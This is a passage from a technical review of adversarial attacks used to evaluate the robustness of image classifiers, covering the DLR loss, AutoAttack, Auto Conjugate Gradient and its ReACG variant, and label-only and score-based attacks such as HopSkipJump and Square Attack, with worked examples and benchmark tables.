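In exact arithmetic this would not stop an l-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds very small values to zero. Suppose the correct class leads a single rival by 2 logits. The rival's probability is then about 0.12, and the gradient is usable. If the network multiplied all its logits by 10, the rival's probability would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision would then round p_y to exactly 1, and the term for the correct class would disappear. If the network multiplied them by 100, the rival's probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds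 to zero. The whole gradient would then be zero, and the attack would stay where it is.

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The rescaled network therefore gives every image the same label as before and has the same adversarial examples, even though the attack on it is now weaker.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero and that PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. They got a much more accurate result by dividing the logits by a constant before the attack. Without this correction, even AutoPGD with cross-entropy only reduced the network's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%. With the loss described next, AutoPGD reduced it to 41.16%.

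### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses the logits directly, without the softmax. It subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. But it still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides by another difference between logits:

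DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are the logits sorted from highest to lowest. Replacing every logit z with az + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the ratio, because b cancels in both differences and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

For example, suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class has the logit of 5. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

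The denominator uses the third-highest logit instead of the second because, while the image is correctly classified, the numerator is the gap between the two highest logits. Dividing that gap by itself would always give −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

If t were the class with the third-highest logit, the original denominator would again make the loss constant, so this version replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1 and the third class as the target, the loss is −4/5, or −0.8. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −400/500, the same value. The attack succeeds if the image ends up in any wrong class, since the target only guides the search.

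Changing the loss strengthened AutoPGD more than the step rule did. Across the 43 networks above, average robust accuracy under AutoPGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.53% with DLR. The last two are close on average, but on individual networks Carlini and Wagner's loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than five better.

Cinà and colleagues saw a much larger difference on ImageNet. In their l-infinity tests, the original AutoPGD code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR by default. The two programs may differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

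Scale invariance does not help when the classifier is discontinuous. On k-Winners-Take-All, the CIFAR-10 defence that FAB failed to break at all, AutoPGD left robust accuracy at 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR. Both are well above the lowest known figure listed by RobustBench, 7.40%, which came from one restart of AutoPGD and 30 of Square Attack.

### AutoAttack and its 2020 evaluation

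Because each attack can fail badly on some networks, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- AutoPGD with targeted DLR, run once for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, also run for nine target classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of any adversarial example within epsilon.
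- Square Attack, run once with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks has 100 iterations. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, while on datasets with more classes they are the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of AutoPGD with DLR gave lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 networks, sometimes by more than ten points.

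In 2020 Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2, using the same settings for every network. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from 180 restarts of a PGD variant. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, so small differences may partly reflect the choice of images.

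The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Its columns give clean accuracy, robust accuracy under each attack, and the robust accuracy claimed in the original paper.

| Defence | Clean | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
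| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang et al. (2020), no adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The network in the last row comes from a paper by Pang and colleagues that proposed a replacement for the usual training loss. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, four points below clean accuracy, and zero under AutoPGD with targeted DLR. Most of this difference comes from the attack's loss, because untargeted DLR with five restarts already reduced robust accuracy to 0.49%.

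A weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. Under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, adversarial interpolation training had a robust accuracy of 71.40%, compared with 44.75% for plain PGD adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 36.45%, below the 44.04% for plain PGD adversarial training.

Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across the 49 networks, it was always less than 12 points worse than the best individual attack, while AutoPGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Combining the attacks still helped, because they can succeed on different images. For bilateral adversarial training, the ensemble reduces accuracy almost two points further than any single attack.

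Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. For randomised defences, they also ran a version that averages 20 gradients before each AutoPGD step.

### How AutoAttack has held up

AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". Many papers report results for both AutoAttack and ordinary PGD, and robust accuracies are higher under PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network has 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

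PGD can still be adequate for comparing similar defences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, trained the same small network with nine methods. PGD with 20 fixed steps overstated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 to 4.2 points relative to AutoAttack, but ranked the methods in the same order, apart from one tie. All nine methods use adversarial training or distillation, and none has a component that would obviously interfere with gradients.

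Stronger attacks have found few adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed on conventional networks. RobustBench lists eleven CIFAR-10 networks whose developers also ran MultiTargeted, another gradient-based attack, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT reduced the top RobustBench network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

Certified networks allow a more direct check, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is strong, although the network was trained to be easy to verify, and its adversarial examples may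 be easier to find than those of most networks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack measures robustness at only one epsilon. If one network's robust accuracy falls faster than another's as epsilon grows, their ranking depends on which epsilon is used. When the researchers varied epsilon under l2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

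Their alternative combines attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives robust accuracy at every epsilon at once. They tested the combination on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used to build it, and it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under l2 and on up to 10 under l-infinity. Their measure covers a range of epsilons, so these results do not mean that AutoAttack overstates robust accuracy at 8/255. Knowing robust accuracy at many epsilons is still useful for certified defences, because papers on them usually report certified accuracy at several radii.

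### The current record on CIFAR-10

The best AutoAttack score in the 2020 evaluation at 8/255 was 59.53%. As of April 2026, the highest on RobustBench is 75.28%, for a network with an added component called MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, still names it the most robust model because of that score. RobustBench ranks it second because an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The network without MeanSparse ranks first, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images.

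The adaptive attack was AutoPGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the defended network normally to get its output, but replaces a troublesome component with a smoother substitute when computing the gradient. RobustBench's results for three MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern:

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoPGD and BPDA |
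|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add between one and two points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under the adaptive attack all three networks do worse than they did without MeanSparse. AutoAttack's error is larger for a defence that adds a neural differential equation to an existing CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack left this defence with 71.28% robust accuracy, but adding adversarial examples that AutoPGD had made for the original network lowered the figure to 64.20%. Croce and colleagues had anticipated such cases, and their leaderboard accepts adaptive attacks from outside researchers.

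The same caution applies to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), which replaces the final layer of the top-ranked network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Wang reports 76.4% robust accuracy, against 74.1% for the original network in his own tests. The new layer involves discrete choices that can change abruptly, which makes ordinary gradient attacks unreliable, so Wang runs AutoPGD on two smoother substitutes, tests the resulting images on the real defence and adds Square Attack. This adaptation is sensible, but he left out FAB and tested both networks under his own attack settings, so 76.4% is not comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%. The claimed gain of 2.3 points is also about the size of the gains that disappeared when others attacked MeanSparse.

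## Auto Conjugate Gradient: a more varied gradient search

AutoPGD adapts its step size but mostly follows the current gradient. The gradient is the steepest direction only at a single point, so following it repeatedly can increase the loss slowly. Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) keeps AutoPGD's rule for halving the step size but chooses a direction that also depends on earlier gradients. The idea comes from the conjugate gradient method, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952 for solving systems of linear equations.

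### The conjugate gradient method on a small hill

Take a function of two variables with its peak at (0, 0):

L(x₁, x₂) = −½(x₁² + 10x₂²).

Its surface is a long ridge that curves ten times more sharply along x₂ than along x₁. The gradient is (−x₁, −10x₂). At (10, 1) the gradient is (−10, −10), which points diagonally, although the peak lies almost entirely in the x₁ direction.

Steepest ascent follows the gradient to the highest point on that line, (8.18, −0.82), which is on the other side of the ridge. The gradient there is (−8.18, 8.18), at a right angle to the first, so the next step crosses back. Each step reduces the distance to the peak only to 9/11 of what it was, and after ten steps the search has zigzagged to (1.34, 0.13).

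The conjugate gradient method makes the same first step. For the second, it adds a multiple β of the previous direction to the new gradient. Here β is 0.669, and the new direction is

(−8.18, 8.18) + 0.669 × (−10, −10) = (−14.88, 1.49).

This points from (8.18, −0.82) straight at the peak, so the second step ends there.

The method chooses β so that moving in the new direction leaves the slope along the old direction unchanged. The first step brought that slope to zero, so it stays at zero during the second. Two directions with this property are called conjugate. On a quadratic hill with d variables, the method reaches the peak in at most d steps if the arithmetic is exact and every step goes to the highest point on its line.

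Problems with very uneven curvature are called ill-conditioned. Yamamura and colleagues designed ACG because such problems sometimes weaken attacks based on steepest ascent.

### How ACG takes a step

Write gₖ for the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ, and sₖ₋₁ for the previous search direction. ACG computes

yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

βₖ = ⟨−gₖ, yₖ₋₁⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁⟩

sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + ηₖ sign(sₖ)).

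The angle brackets denote the dot product. The second line is the Hestenes–Stiefel coefficient, one of several formulas for β that give the same value on a quadratic but differ on other functions. P and ηₖ are the projection and the step size, as in AutoPGD. The first step has no previous direction to add, so it uses the gradient alone.

Suppose an image had only two colour values. Let the previous gradient and the previous direction both be (1, 2), and let the new gradient be (3, −1). Then y is (−2, 3) and β is 9/4, or 2.25. The new direction is

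(3, −1) + 2.25 × (1, 2) = (5.25, 3.5).

The gradient alone would raise the first value and lower the second, while ACG raises both. If epsilon is 8/255, the step size is 4/255 and the values have so far changed by 6/255 and −2/255, a plain gradient step brings the changes to (10, −6) in units of 1/255, and the projection clips them to (8, −6). The ACG step brings them to (10, 2), which the projection clips to (8, 2).

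The coefficient β can also be negative. If the previous gradient and direction were both (2, 4) and the new gradient is (1, 3), β is −2/3 and the new direction is (−1/3, 1/3). ACG then lowers the first value although the gradient is positive there. Some versions of the conjugate gradient method replace a negative β with zero, which returns the search to the plain gradient, but ACG keeps the negative value.

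When ACG halves its step size, it returns to the best image found so far, as AutoPGD does. It also restores the image just before it and the direction that led from that image to the best one. Otherwise, the next β would combine gradients from unrelated parts of the search.

ACG loses the guarantee of reaching the peak in d steps because a network's loss isn't quadratic, ACG doesn't search for the highest point on each line, and the sign function discards much of the direction. On the hill above, the second gradient and the second conjugate direction have the same signs, so a sign step would be the same for both. ACG differs from a plain gradient attack only where the added term changes the sign of an entry. Experiments are needed to show whether that helps on real networks.

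### ACG against AutoPGD

Yamamura and colleagues compared the two attacks on 64 networks from RobustBench, 42 of them trained on CIFAR-10. All the attacks used the l-infinity norm and Carlini and Wagner's (CW) loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit.

With one run each, ACG had a higher attack success rate than AutoPGD on every network but one. A single ACG run matched or beat five AutoPGD runs on about three quarters of the networks. The second result matters more in practice because five runs take five times as much computation. Running times for equal numbers of iterations were nearly the same, since both attacks spend most of their time computing gradients and calculating β takes only two extra products of vectors.

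The gains were consistent but small, often less than one percentage point. Adding ACG to AutoAttack changed almost nothing in the results. AutoAttack's nine targeted AutoPGD runs may already find most of the adversarial examples that a single untargeted run misses.

Cinà and colleagues criticise the literature on gradient attacks because each new attack tends to beat its predecessors in an experiment with its own settings. Yamamura and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by giving both attacks the same loss and step-size rule, but the evidence for ACG comes mainly from its developers.

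### Diversity and changes of target

Yamamura and colleagues attribute the gain to a more varied search. To measure variety, they define a Diversity Index on a graph whose points are the images visited during an attack. Two points are linked if the distance between them is below a threshold. The index measures how strongly the linked points cluster, averaged over thresholds up to the size of the allowed region, and is higher when the points are spread out than when they form a few tight groups. ACG's searches scored higher than AutoPGD's.

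They also tracked which wrong class had the highest logit at each iteration. Increasing the CW loss raises only that class's logit relative to the correct one's, so that class acts as the attack's target without being chosen in advance. For example, a cat image might have logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 2.9 for frog, so the attack starts by pushing towards dog. If no perturbation within epsilon can make the model predict dog, but one can make it predict frog, a search that keeps dog as its target will fail. A longer move may put frog ahead of dog, and the next gradient then pushes towards frog. ACG changed targets more than AutoPGD did.

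This explanation fits Croce and Hein's finding that nine targeted runs of AutoPGD usually beat five untargeted restarts. But ACG both adds the conjugate direction and drops AutoPGD's momentum. Momentum shortens the jump when a gradient changes sign, as in the earlier example where a colour value went from 8 to −2. In ACG, the same step size and a negative direction would take the value to −8. Some of ACG's longer moves may therefore come from the lack of momentum and not from the conjugate direction.

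A high Diversity Index does not by itself make an attack effective. Picking images at random from the allowed region would give widely spread points but find few adversarial examples on a robust network. To show that diversity causes the gain, an experiment would have to vary diversity while holding the rest of the attack fixed.

### ReACG

A later version of the attack came close to such a test. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that longer moves between successive images would make the attack change target more often. Their attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), makes two changes to ACG.

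The first deals with very large coefficients. Averaged over 10,000 images, the absolute value of β was below 10 in some iterations but reached about 500 in others. When β is that large, the new gradient hardly affects the sum, so the new direction is almost a multiple of the old one. If β is also positive, the sign step repeats the previous one. Early in an attack, when steps are as wide as the allowed range, the previous step has already put nearly every colour value at an edge of that range, so repeating it hardly changes the image.

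ReACG compares the absolute value of β with the average entry-by-entry ratio of the new gradient to the old direction. If the absolute value is larger, ReACG recalculates β from gradients scaled to length one and uses the new value if it is smaller.

The second change moves the checkpoints at which the attack may halve its step. An automatic search over five CIFAR-10 networks gave a first interval of 43% of the run, compared with 22% in AutoPGD. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints fall at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack explores with large steps for about twice as many iterations as AutoPGD does.

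Yamamura, Oe and colleagues then ran AutoPGD, ACG and ReACG on 30 other networks, ten each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each attack ran once for 100 iterations, starting from the original image. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Network | AutoPGD, CW | ACG, CW | ReACG, CW | AutoPGD, DLR | ACG, DLR | ReACG, DLR |
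|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.92% | 71.66% | 71.60% | 71.99% | 71.53% | 71.41% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.57% | 71.25% | 71.17% | 71.58% | 71.32% | 71.13% |
| Gowal (2021), WideResNet-70-16 | 67.75% | 67.26% | 67.19% | 68.33% | 67.21% | 67.00% |
| Bai, ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% | 69.38% | 69.86% | 69.72% |

These results also compare ACG with AutoPGD a second time, on newer networks than most of those in the 2022 test. With the CW loss, ACG lowered robust accuracy more than AutoPGD did on 27 of the 30 networks. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks where ACG did better, the difference was 0.17 to 0.49 percentage points, or 17 to 49 of the 10,000 test images. All three exceptions were networks by Bai and colleagues that combine two classifiers, and on one of them, for CIFAR-100, AutoPGD lowered accuracy by 0.94 points more. ACG is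 therefore useful alongside AutoPGD but cannot safely replace it.

ReACG's further gains over ACG were smaller, averaging 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 with the CW loss and 0.16 with DLR. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues write in their introduction that ReACG outperformed the older attacks on more than 90% of the 30 networks. With the CW loss, it beat AutoPGD on 27 networks and ACG on 27, but it beat both on only 25. With DLR, it beat both on 28.

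On the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was typically ahead of ACG in runs of up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead from 400 upwards. On ImageNet, ReACG led at every length tested, from 50 to 1,000 iterations. An evaluator who can run 400 or more iterations on CIFAR-10 therefore has little reason to prefer ReACG.

Even the best of these single runs is weaker than AutoAttack. On Peng's network, ReACG with DLR reduced robust accuracy to 71.41%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 71.07%, according to RobustBench. This gap of 34 images is about three times ReACG's gain over ACG on that network, though ReACG needed far less computation than AutoAttack.

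### How strong is the case for diversity?

The most informative test for this question rescaled β and kept ACG's original checkpoints. Because only the coefficient changed, it gives better evidence than the original comparison with AutoPGD. Rescaling made β smaller and the moves longer. Across nine networks and two loss functions, it lowered robust accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.30 points. With the complete ReACG attack, the target class also changed at least once on more images.

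The differences between datasets also support this. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a search that tries several targets should gain more on ImageNet. With the CW loss, ACG outperformed AutoPGD by 0.36 to 0.70 points on ImageNet, a larger margin than on most of the CIFAR-10 networks. But the ImageNet tests also used larger images, a smaller epsilon of 4/255 and different kinds of network, any of which could have contributed.

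Other results fit the diversity hypothesis less well. On Bai's CIFAR-10 network with the CW loss, AutoPGD did best, ACG second best and ReACG worst. If more varied searches were always stronger, this order would be reversed. ACG's lead over ReACG in long runs on CIFAR-10 is also hard to explain by diversity alone. The new checkpoints provide little evidence about the hypothesis, since the automatic search selected them for low robust accuracy and high loss, not for diversity.

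Diversity probably accounts for part of ACG's advantage, especially when an image has several plausible wrong classes and the attack is run only once. But rescaling β changes both where the search goes and how widely it spreads, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a more diverse search from that of a better-directed one.

### ACG in other norms

Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG only under l-infinity. The sign step suits that norm because it moves every colour value by the same amount. An l2 version needs another rule, such as scaling the direction to length one, and an l1 version needs a third. Croce and Hein published a separate l1 version of AutoPGD in 2021, so changing the step rule alone may not give good results under a new norm.

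The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes ACG for l1, l2 and l-infinity in its *art.attacks.evasion* module. The documentation cites the 2022 paper but gives no formula for the l1 and l2 steps. ART's version of AutoPGD did poorly in AttackBench.

Several defaults also differ from the published attack. ACG's original rule starts with a step size of 2ε, while the toolbox defaults to 0.1 regardless of ε. For an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, a step of 0.1 is larger than the full width of the allowed range. For an l2 budget of 0.5, it is a tenth of the 2ε that AutoPGD's rule would set, so the search may explore much less. The default ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10.

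The toolbox uses five random starts by default and lists cross-entropy and DLR as named losses, but not the CW loss from the 2022 comparison. It can also use any loss the user has attached to the classifier. Anyone who reports an l2 attack from this library as "ACG" should state the step size, loss and number of starts, since the published l-infinity results don't show how well the l2 version works.

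## HopSkipJump and query budgets: attacking with labels alone

AutoPGD and ACG need gradients, so an attacker without the network's weights cannot run them on it directly. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump (HSJA), which needs only the predicted label. PGD starts near the original image and looks for a wrong label, while HSJA starts from a misclassified image, usually far from the original, and moves closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

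### How one iteration works

HSJA first needs a misclassified image. In the untargeted version, where any wrong label will do, it blends the original image with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes. It then repeats three operations:

1. Search the line between the misclassified image and the original for the point where the label changes. A binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. HSJA keeps the misclassified end of the last, very short interval.
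2. Estimate the boundary's normal at that point, which is the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Take a step along the normal. In iteration t, the first length it tries is the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the label at the new point is correct, halve the step until it is wrong.

The third operation usually moves the image away from the original, but this helps the attack find a closer adversarial image, as a two-dimensional example shows. Put the original at (0, 0) and suppose the classifier is wrong wherever the second coordinate is at least 1. The binary search has reached (3, 1), at a distance of 3.16. The normal there is (0, 1), so a step of 3.16 leads to (3, 4.16). The line from this point back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), at a distance of 1.23. One more iteration reduces the distance to 1.07, and the smallest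 possible is 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary between two classes, the search converges to a point where the line to the original image is perpendicular to the boundary. That point may be only locally the nearest, so HSJA can miss a closer adversarial example in another direction.

### Estimating the normal from labels

Let φ(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and −1 if it gets it right. At the boundary point xₜ, HSJA draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length one, moves a small distance δ along each, and records the labels. The basic estimate is

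ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b.

The attack reverses each direction that leads to the correct label, then averages the results with the directions that lead to a wrong label. Suppose that, of the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), only the first two give a wrong label. Reversing the other two makes all four point right or up, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), points into the misclassified region.

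Chen and colleagues show that, for a smooth boundary, the expected direction of this estimate approaches the true normal as δ shrinks. They set δ to the distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, the probes for an image at a distance of 1 have length 1/3,072. The paper's appendix describes probes ten times as long. Either length changes a typical colour value by far less than one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour scale, so HSJA in this form would fail on a service that rounds its inputs to 8 bits.

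The binary search stops near the boundary, not exactly on it, so one label may dominate. If all the probes gave a wrong label, the basic estimate would just be an average of random directions. HSJA therefore subtracts the mean label φ̄ before averaging:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

Suppose 80 of 100 probes are misclassified. The mean label is 0.6, so a misclassified probe gets a weight of 0.4 and a correctly classified one gets −1.6. Each probe with the rarer label counts for more, and the weights sum to zero. If all 100 labels agree, the estimate is zero, as it should be, because the probes gave no information about direction. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean lowers the variance of the estimate when the labels are sufficiently unbalanced.

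Even with balanced labels, the estimate is rough. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, a random direction has an average component of about √(2/(πd)) along the normal, or 0.014 on CIFAR-10. Averaging B signed directions keeps this component and leaves a random remainder of length about 1/√B. With 100 probes the remainder is 0.1, so the estimate is about 82 degrees from the true normal, close to the 90 degrees at which it would be useless. With 529 probes, the number in iteration 28, the angle is about 72 degrees.

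### The l2 and l-infinity versions

As in PGD, the l2 version scales its direction to length one and the l-infinity version uses only the signs. To return to the boundary, the l2 version searches along a straight line to the original image, while the l-infinity version adjusts a single limit and clips any change that exceeds it. For example, if three values have changed by 8, −3 and 5, a limit of 4 clips the changes to 4, −3 and 4. Moving halfway back along a straight line would give 4, −1.5 and 2.5. The largest change is 4 in both cases, but clipping keeps more of the perturbation.

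The l-infinity version needs a more precise binary search than the l2 version. The l2 search stops when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) of its original length, which takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity search stops at d^(−2), which takes 24.

### Counting the queries

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate normals. Chen and colleagues use 100 probes in the first iteration and 100√t in iteration t. The table adds up the queries for the l2 version on CIFAR-10, including the final binary search but not the queries that find the starting image. It assumes that the first step length always works, so real totals are slightly higher.

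| Iterations | Probes for normals | Binary searches | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 838 | 108 | 951 |
| 10 | 2,247 | 198 | 2,455 |
| 28 | 10,122 | 522 | 10,672 |
| 50 | 23,904 | 918 | 24,872 |

A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows only about five iterations. "HSJA with 10 iterations" and "HSJA with 10,000 queries" describe very different attacks, and a report that gives the number of iterations but not the number of queries should also state the initial batch size.

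### From distances to success rates

HSJA returns a distance for each image, while a robustness claim concerns a fixed epsilon, so the distances must be converted to a success rate. The attack success rate at epsilon is the share of attacked images whose distance is at most epsilon. The median distance is the epsilon at which the success rate reaches 50%.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on each of two undefended networks. The table gives the median distance for one of them, a 20-layer ResNet, under three attacks that use only labels. Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified. Opt Attack estimates how the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction.

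| Norm and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| l2, Opt Attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| l2, HSJA | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| l-infinity, Boundary Attack | 32.4/255 | 26.8/255 | 4.8/255 |
| l-infinity, Opt Attack | 32.6/255 | 24.5/255 | 18.6/255 |
| l-infinity, HSJA | 5.9/255 | 2.0/255 | 1.3/255 |

At the usual l2 limit of 0.5, HSJA succeeds on fewer than half the images with 1,000 queries and on more than half with 5,000. At 8/255 in l-infinity, it succeeds on around 70% with 1,000 queries, a rate Boundary Attack reaches only after 20,000. These rates use the narrower definition of ASR, which excludes images the network misclassified before the attack.

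The table also shows why one query budget is not enough. At 5,000 queries, Boundary Attack's median l2 distance is three times Opt Attack's, but at 20,000 Boundary Attack's is slightly smaller. A curve over budgets shows such crossings and whether the success rate has levelled off by the time the queries run out. If it is still rising, the final robust accuracy depends on where the evaluator chose to stop.

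Another crossing appears in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), which ran targeted l2 attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong class, on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. One was Biased Boundary Attack (BAGS), which favours some random steps over others. The researchers also trained an algorithm to adjust each attack's settings while the attack ran. The table gives the mean distance, followed by the success rate at their chosen epsilon of 3.

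| Attack and network | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGS, default settings, standard training | 8.27 | 7.86 | 7.26 | 5% |
| BAGS, tuned, standard training | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 100% |
| HSJA, default settings, standard training | 3.42 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 100% |
| HSJA, default settings, adversarial training | 3.73 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 100% |

Tuned BAGS is well ahead of HSJA at 1,000 queries and slightly behind at 5,000. With default settings, BAGS looks almost useless. Tuning barely improved HSJA, from 0.41 to 0.39, so its published settings seem to suit ordinary classifiers. The results agree well with the original paper, where the median distance for targeted HSJA at 5,000 queries was 0.41 on the ResNet.

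### Square Attack and the value of scores

A query gives HSJA no information unless the label can change. An attacker who receives the score for every class can measure progress while the label is still correct. Square Attack does this by tracking the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it succeeds when the difference becomes negative.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, describes the l-infinity version of the attack. The attack begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel of a stripe by epsilon. It then picks a square at a random position and changes the perturbation inside it, again to plus or minus epsilon in each channel. It keeps the new square if the score difference falls and discards it otherwise. Square changes work well because they have an especially strong effect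 on convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches.

Square Attack stays within epsilon throughout, so each run tests only one epsilon. The distances from a single HSJA run can be compared with any epsilon, but if the run stops early, the misclassified image may still be too far from the original to count. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries, which allow up to 5,000 different proposals but only about 16 iterations of HSJA.

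Attacks that use scores do much better than label-only attacks on robust networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared Square Attack, which uses scores, with SignFlip, which uses only labels like HopSkipJump, on ImageNet at 4/255. It counted any change in the network's prediction as a success. The table shows the success rates on three robust networks.

| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
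|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Square Attack alone finds between a third and two fifths as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack, and SignFlip finds less than a tenth as many. This experiment did not include HSJA, which might do better than SignFlip. Still, a low success rate from a label-only attack on a robust network is weak evidence that few adversarial examples exist.

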